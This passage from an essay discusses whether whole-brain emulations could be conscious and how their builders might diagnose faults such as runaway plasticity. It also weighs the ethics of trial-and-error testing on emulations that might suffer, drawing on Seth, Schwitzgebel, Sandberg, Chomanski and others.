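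Like Chalmers, Seth mentions that simulated rain isn't wet. The example doesn't settle their disagreement, which is about whether consciousness is more like rain or more like computation. Seth doesn't require life to be based on carbon, and he admits that his case may be wrong altogether.

Several replies challenge Seth's argument from prediction to life. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes a biological view of consciousness but thinks Seth's reliance on prediction is probably a mistake. *Steam-engine naturalism* also finds problems with this reliance. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. This is a serious difficulty, since ordinary software can learn by correcting its predictions. Seth could appeal instead to self-rebuilding, which few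 machines do, but he would then have to explain why it matters for experience as well as for survival.

*Diverse Intelligence* goes further and considers it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on which materials could support consciousness, partly because engineers can combine evolved and artificial parts. *Is biology necessary for consciousness?* finds Seth's argument inconclusive without claiming that AI is likely to be conscious. That verdict seems the fairest, because Seth has shown that many people assume Chalmers's view too quickly but hasn't shown that it is false.

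### When a lack of experience would be a malfunction

Whether an emulation feels anything is a separate question from whether it works. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, notes that even if a finite set of brain processes explained all human behavior, an emulation that reproduced all those processes might not be conscious.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, distinguishes two claims within biological naturalism. One is that consciousness requires some broad ability that ordinary computers can't achieve. The other is that computers could match all of a conscious animal's broad abilities and still feel nothing. Only the first implies that a brain emulated on an ordinary computer would malfunction.

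Schwitzgebel thinks neither claim is compelling. To defend the claim about abilities, someone would have to name an ability that consciousness needs and show that computers can't have it. The leading candidates, such as monitoring one's own mental states, look achievable. If computers could match those abilities and feel nothing, consciousness would be strangely unimportant to psychology. That view also raises the question of whether intelligent aliens with a different chemistry would lack experience too.

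Seth accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligent behaviour may count as real intelligence, so an emulation could work without feeling anything. He also speculates that some forms of intelligence may depend on biological processes that no computer could simulate well enough. If human thought is one of those forms, an emulation would malfunction.

An emulation that lacked experience would malfunction only if experience changed what neurons do in a way the model left out, as in some of the theories of emergence that Shores discusses. Experience does seem to affect behaviour, since people with toothache go to the dentist. But if pain acts through neurons, as hunger does, an emulation would behave the same way without needing to feel anything.

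Few theories imply that an emulation without consciousness would behave abnormally. This would follow if a non-physical mind acts on the brain, as Descartes believed. It also follows from Penrose's theory, which links consciousness to physical processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Johnjoe McFadden locates consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field, which he thinks influences when neurons fire. His theory suggests that simulating the field would not produce consciousness, but an emulation that included the field's effects could still behave normally.

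| Theory | Would an accurate emulation on an ordinary computer think or feel? | Does the theory predict a malfunction? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning depends on history (Davidson, Dretske, Millikan) | A scanned copy's thoughts would probably have meaning | No |
| Organisation is enough for experience (Chalmers) | It would feel what the original felt | No |
| Integrated information theory (Tononi) | It would lack the original's experiences | No |
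| Only living things are conscious (Seth) | It would feel nothing | Only if computers also can't reproduce some biological ability |
| Consciousness is an electromagnetic field (McFadden) | It would feel nothing | Only if the model leaves out the field's effects |
| Consciousness needs physics that no algorithm can reproduce (Penrose) | Nobody could build one | Yes |
| A non-physical mind acts on neurons (Descartes) | Not without such a mind | Yes |

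If Penrose or Descartes were right, neurons in living brains should sometimes fire in ways that no computable model of their inputs and chemistry could explain. Nobody has convincingly shown that they do. A failed emulation wouldn't be good evidence that they do, because a wrong synapse strength or a missing ion channel would be a much more likely cause.

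## Finding and repairing faults under each route

If a wrong synapse strength or a missing ion channel made an emulation fail, its builders would have to find the error among at least 100 trillion synapses, in circuits whose purpose they might not know. People building a brain-systems simulation know what each part should do, so they can test the parts one at a time. Emulation is attractive because its builders don't have to understand the circuits, but without that understanding a failure is hard to diagnose.

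### Testing parts and testing a copied brain

Suppose a brain-systems simulation has 20 modules and one of them is faulty. If the builders have a simple working substitute for each module, like the placeholders Yamakawa recommends, they can replace half of the modules still in question at a time and see whether the fault disappears. Five rounds are enough to find the faulty module. This doesn't work as well if the fault is in how modules interact, because two modules that work alone may still disrupt each other, and 20 modules form 190 pairs.

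A module can also pass its own test but be too unreliable for the joined system. Suppose it makes one error every 3,600 steps on average, and the other modules can't recover from it. The module has a 76 per cent chance of passing a test of 1,000 steps. At one step a second, the whole system would fail after only an hour on average.

The builders of an emulation have no healthy replacement for a faulty part, such as the left temporal lobe, because its connections fit only the brain of the person being emulated. But they can record every voltage in the model and rerun it from a saved state with a single value changed.

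Builders of an emulation can also use what neurologists have learned from brain injuries. If the emulation spoke fluently but made no sense, they would look at the back of the left temporal lobe, where damage often has that effect. This would narrow the search, but the region still has a vast number of synapses. Symptoms would be less helpful if the builders had used a wrong value for every neuron of one type, since the effects would appear all over the brain. That fault would be easier to repair, though, because they would only have to correct one number.

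### A system that fails after an hour

If a system reasons well for an hour and then becomes incoherent, its builders should, under either route, run it several more times with different random numbers and note when it fails. If it failed by chance at a constant rate, after an hour on average, the probability that five runs would all fail between the 50th and 70th minutes is about 1 in 35,000. Failures that cluster like this suggest that something is building up or running out.

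In a brain-systems simulation, the builders could check these causes:

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Working memory fills with old items | Empty it after 50 minutes and see whether the system keeps reasoning |
| A module that learns as it runs has overwritten an earlier skill | Put back the version saved at the start |
| The module that selects actions gets stuck on one choice | Give it the recorded inputs again, with the other modules disconnected |
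| Two modules amplify each other's errors | Replace one module's output with a recording from a good run |
| An ordinary programming error uses up the computer's memory | Run the software for an hour without giving it any problems to solve |

Each test of a brain-systems simulation points to a part or connection that someone designed. Repairing it may cause new faults, because modules trained together adjust to one another's quirks, so the builders may have to retrain a corrected module's neighbours.

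In an emulation, the delay before a fault appears helps the builders find its cause. Membrane voltages and transmitter supplies settle within seconds, so a wrong starting value for either would have shown up early. The builders should suspect slower processes, such as plasticity. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the basic learning rule, which strengthens synapses between neurons that are active together, needs something to stop runaway growth. Suppose the recurrent strength w starts at 0.95 and faulty plasticity raises it by 0.1 per cent a minute. Activity, which is I / (1 − w) for an input I, rises from 20 to 47 times the input in half an hour. By the 52nd minute w has passed 1, and activity grows without limit.

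| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Plasticity without enough stabilisation | Restart from the beginning with the synapses fixed |
| A hormone or neuromodulator drifts out of range | Hold it at its level from the tenth minute |
| The model leaves out a substance that matters | Add it, using measurements from other brains |
| The program updates the neurons too rarely | Halve the time step |
| The emulation gets too little sensory input | Give it a richer simulated world |
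| The scan missed some connections | Retrace the images of the area where activity first becomes abnormal |
| The original person had the same problem | Check their medical history |

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes the test of the time step. Too large a step can make neurons fire together when they shouldn't, and the effect gradually disappears as the step gets smaller. This false synchrony would probably appear long before an hour had passed, so the time step is an unlikely cause here. Lack of sensory input is also unlikely, since it usually takes more than an hour to impair thought. Unstable plasticity and slow chemical changes are more likely causes.

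The tests can be slow and hard to interpret. At 1/120 of human speed, repeating the simulated hour takes five days, and halving the time step roughly doubles that. An emulation with fixed synapses couldn't form lasting new memories, so testers would have to distinguish this expected amnesia from the incoherence they were investigating. The area where activity first becomes abnormal might only be reacting to a fault elsewhere.

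Repairing the fault could be even harder. The builders can retrace the images, but scanning destroyed the original brain, so they can't measure anything the images don't show. They could adjust values until the emulation stayed coherent, but several adjustments might achieve this, and some would leave the fault in place and compensate for it elsewhere. The emulation might then fail again in a situation nobody had tested.

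### Checking a model against a brain

Builders would prefer to find an emulation's faults before they show up as incoherent speech. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the field has no standard criteria for evaluating emulations, and they want emulations tested on behaviour and responses to disturbance as well as on predictions of neural activity. *The scientific case for brain simulations* (2019) adds that researchers haven't settled which features of a spike train a model should reproduce, and predicts that several models, rather than one, will usually fit the data.

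Modellers test predictions of activity by fitting a model to part of a recording and predicting the rest. ZAPBench, released in 2025, turns the zebrafish recording into a shared test of this kind. Competing models predict up to 32 frames ahead, or about half a minute, and their training data leaves out one of the nine visual settings. A model that does well has captured something about how the activity unfolds, but a test this short couldn't reveal a fault that takes an hour to develop. Another benchmark, Brain-Score, ranks artificial networks partly by how well they predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual systems. A network can score well without having a brain's wiring, so a high score doesn't show that it's an emulation.

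A model can match a recording perfectly and still have the wrong mechanism. Suppose neuron C excites both A and B, so that A and B always fire together. A model in which A excites B may fit the recording just as well. Stimulating A alone would reveal the error, because B would fire in the model but not in the animal. Zanichelli and colleagues cite evidence that fitting neurons also takes far less data from such experiments than from passive recordings. In a human, though, surgeons could stimulate only a tiny fraction of the neurons before the scan, and nobody could go back to the original brain to test the rest.

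Connecting a brain model to a body tests whether the model's errors matter for behaviour. If the behaviour doesn't match the animal's, something is wrong, but the cause could be missing anatomy, too few recordings or a poor choice of neuron model. The body can also hide faults in the brain model. In Eon's fly, for example, the trained walking programs could do this.

Linssen and Koene recommend assessing a human emulation with both network measurements and psychological tests. The network measurements include firing rates, the intervals between spikes, and how synchronously neurons fire. The psychological tests cover skills such as planning, language and recalling personal memories. In one test, the *n*-back task, a person watches a sequence of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one *n* places earlier. If testers repeated a few such tasks every ten minutes, they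 could see which ability declined first in the system that fails after an hour.

An emulation's test results should match the original person's, including the poor ones, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. Linssen and Koene suggest testing soon after the upload, because becoming an emulation could itself change a person's goals and personality. They add that there is no standard set of tests for either networks or behaviour, and that passing even a comprehensive set wouldn't prove that the copy was faithful.

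#### From worms to mammals

Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to use worms, larval zebrafish and flies to work out which details a model needs before moving on to mammals. That last step depends on inferring neurons' behavior from their structure. Encouragingly, Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in one area of mouse cortex.

Starting with small animals is a sensible way to find faults cheaply and without risking a human mind. If a fly model fails whenever its builders leave out neuropeptides, they learn that the model needs them. But success in a fly wouldn't show that a human emulation could follow an argument for more than an hour. An emulated mouse would be a better test of whether a mammal's cortex stays stable, but it couldn't report that its thoughts had become confused. Some faults might therefore first appear in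 an emulated person.

### The moral cost of trial and error

If emulations can suffer, each failed test might harm someone. Because chance affects the outcome, builders investigating ten possible causes might run the emulation 20 times for each. If each run lasts an hour, that makes 200 hours of experience, much of it ending in confusion. Starting from a state saved at the 50th minute and running for ten minutes would reduce this to about 33 hours, but the shorter runs could miss a cause that builds up slowly.

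Kent asks whether living exactly the same life many times is better than living it once. One could also ask whether living exactly the same bad hour many times is worse than living it once. If exact repetition adds nothing, the builders could replay the failure with the same random numbers and take more measurements without doing more harm. But most of their tests would change something, so the emulation would have a new experience each time.

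Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he would assume that an emulation might have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. This would make many experiments kinder, but it would also change the brain being tested, so a model that stayed stable on painkillers might not be stable without them.

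Sandberg expects that flawed early scans of people could produce brain-damaged emulations, and he thinks their makers would have a duty to care for them. He argues that if it would be wrong to let a biological person in the same condition die, it would also be wrong to switch off the emulation. He warns that this could leave many emulated "patients" who need a lot of computing power and have no realistic chance of a cure. He told Gizmodo that some might have lives not worth living or be unable to express their wishes.

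Sandberg considers storing such emulations but leaves open whether that would be right. Storage seems better than the alternatives when an emulation is in distress and nobody can help it. A paused emulation presumably feels nothing, and its builders might later learn how to repair it. They would still need to decide who would be responsible for restarting it.

It may also matter how long the emulation has been running. Sandberg points out that an emulation restored from a backup loses only its memories since the backup. If the builders restart a faulty copy from the scan, they erase all of the person's life since the copy began running, which could be an hour or ten years. Even erasing an hour is controversial. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, lists discarding imperfect emulations among the main ethical issues.

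#### Objections to making emulations at all

Some philosophers think the risk of suffering is a reason not to build conscious machines. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) describes arguments by Thomas Metzinger, John Basl and Sander Beckers that engineering errors could cause enormous suffering without anyone noticing. Metzinger favours banning research that aims at artificial consciousness, while Basl favours milder precautions.

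Such suffering would be hard to detect. *The problem of artificial suffering* points out that introspection is arguably our only source of information about what suffering feels like, and that nobody has a mature theory of consciousness. Sandberg suggests asking a human emulation whether it is in pain, but an incoherent one might not give a reliable answer. Its builders could also compare its activity with the brain activity of people in pain. This would help if the emulation suffered in a way people do, but a fault might cause a kind of distress that no person has ever had.

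Chomanski focuses on a different danger, that emulations would be at the mercy of whoever controlled their computers. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child for a man named Balthasar, but who would also put a device in the child's body that lets Balthasar change the child's personality or kill it. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone is reliably just, but not in a world of sadists. Our world is neither, and he concludes that creating emulations here is acceptable only if institutions restrain the people who control them. He thinks competing institutions would protect emulations better than a single central authority.

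This answers the fear of abuse well, but Chomanski assumes that builders can already prevent needless suffering and recognise any that occurs. Competition doesn't give them that ability and could make the problem worse. Linssen and Koene warn that cheaper, less detailed emulations might be prone to mental disorders, including some that no biological brain has. They propose minimum standards of fidelity and clear rules on who is liable for defects.

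Brain-systems simulation largely avoids these problems while its builders are testing separate parts. Few people would worry about deleting a faulty module for recognising digits. But if the assembled system might be conscious, its builders would face the same problems with less guidance, because they would have no original person whose pain they could compare with the system's.

### Whether to build emulations before understanding brains

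The moral harm of failed emulations is a reason to wait until researchers understand brains better. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, give reasons not to wait. They think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects on society more gradual. They also think, less firmly, that scanning brains before fully understanding them may be safer, because there would then be more emulations at the start.

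Eckersley and Sandberg's other main concern is computer security. If thieves could easily take over computing power, emulation would be more likely to destabilise relations between countries. If computers could be kept secure, they would favour publishing the emulation software openly, but if not, openness might be more dangerous. Publishing the software would help with debugging, because outsiders could look for faults, but it would also let anyone who stole a person's scan run copies of that person.

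The case for emulating brains before understanding them looks weaker given how often the first emulations might fail. A larger starting population would be no advantage if many of its members were ill and nobody knew how to treat them. Starting sooner would also leave less time for tests on animals.

Understanding brains first carries its own risk, because AI developers could use the knowledge. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Sandberg and Randal Koene considered this risk and concluded that work on emulation need not help AI research much. One reason could be that emulation doesn't depend on understanding the brain's algorithms. That is plausible if the first emulations work. If they don't, their builders may have to learn what the faulty circuits do before they can repair them, and would then gain the knowledge that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.
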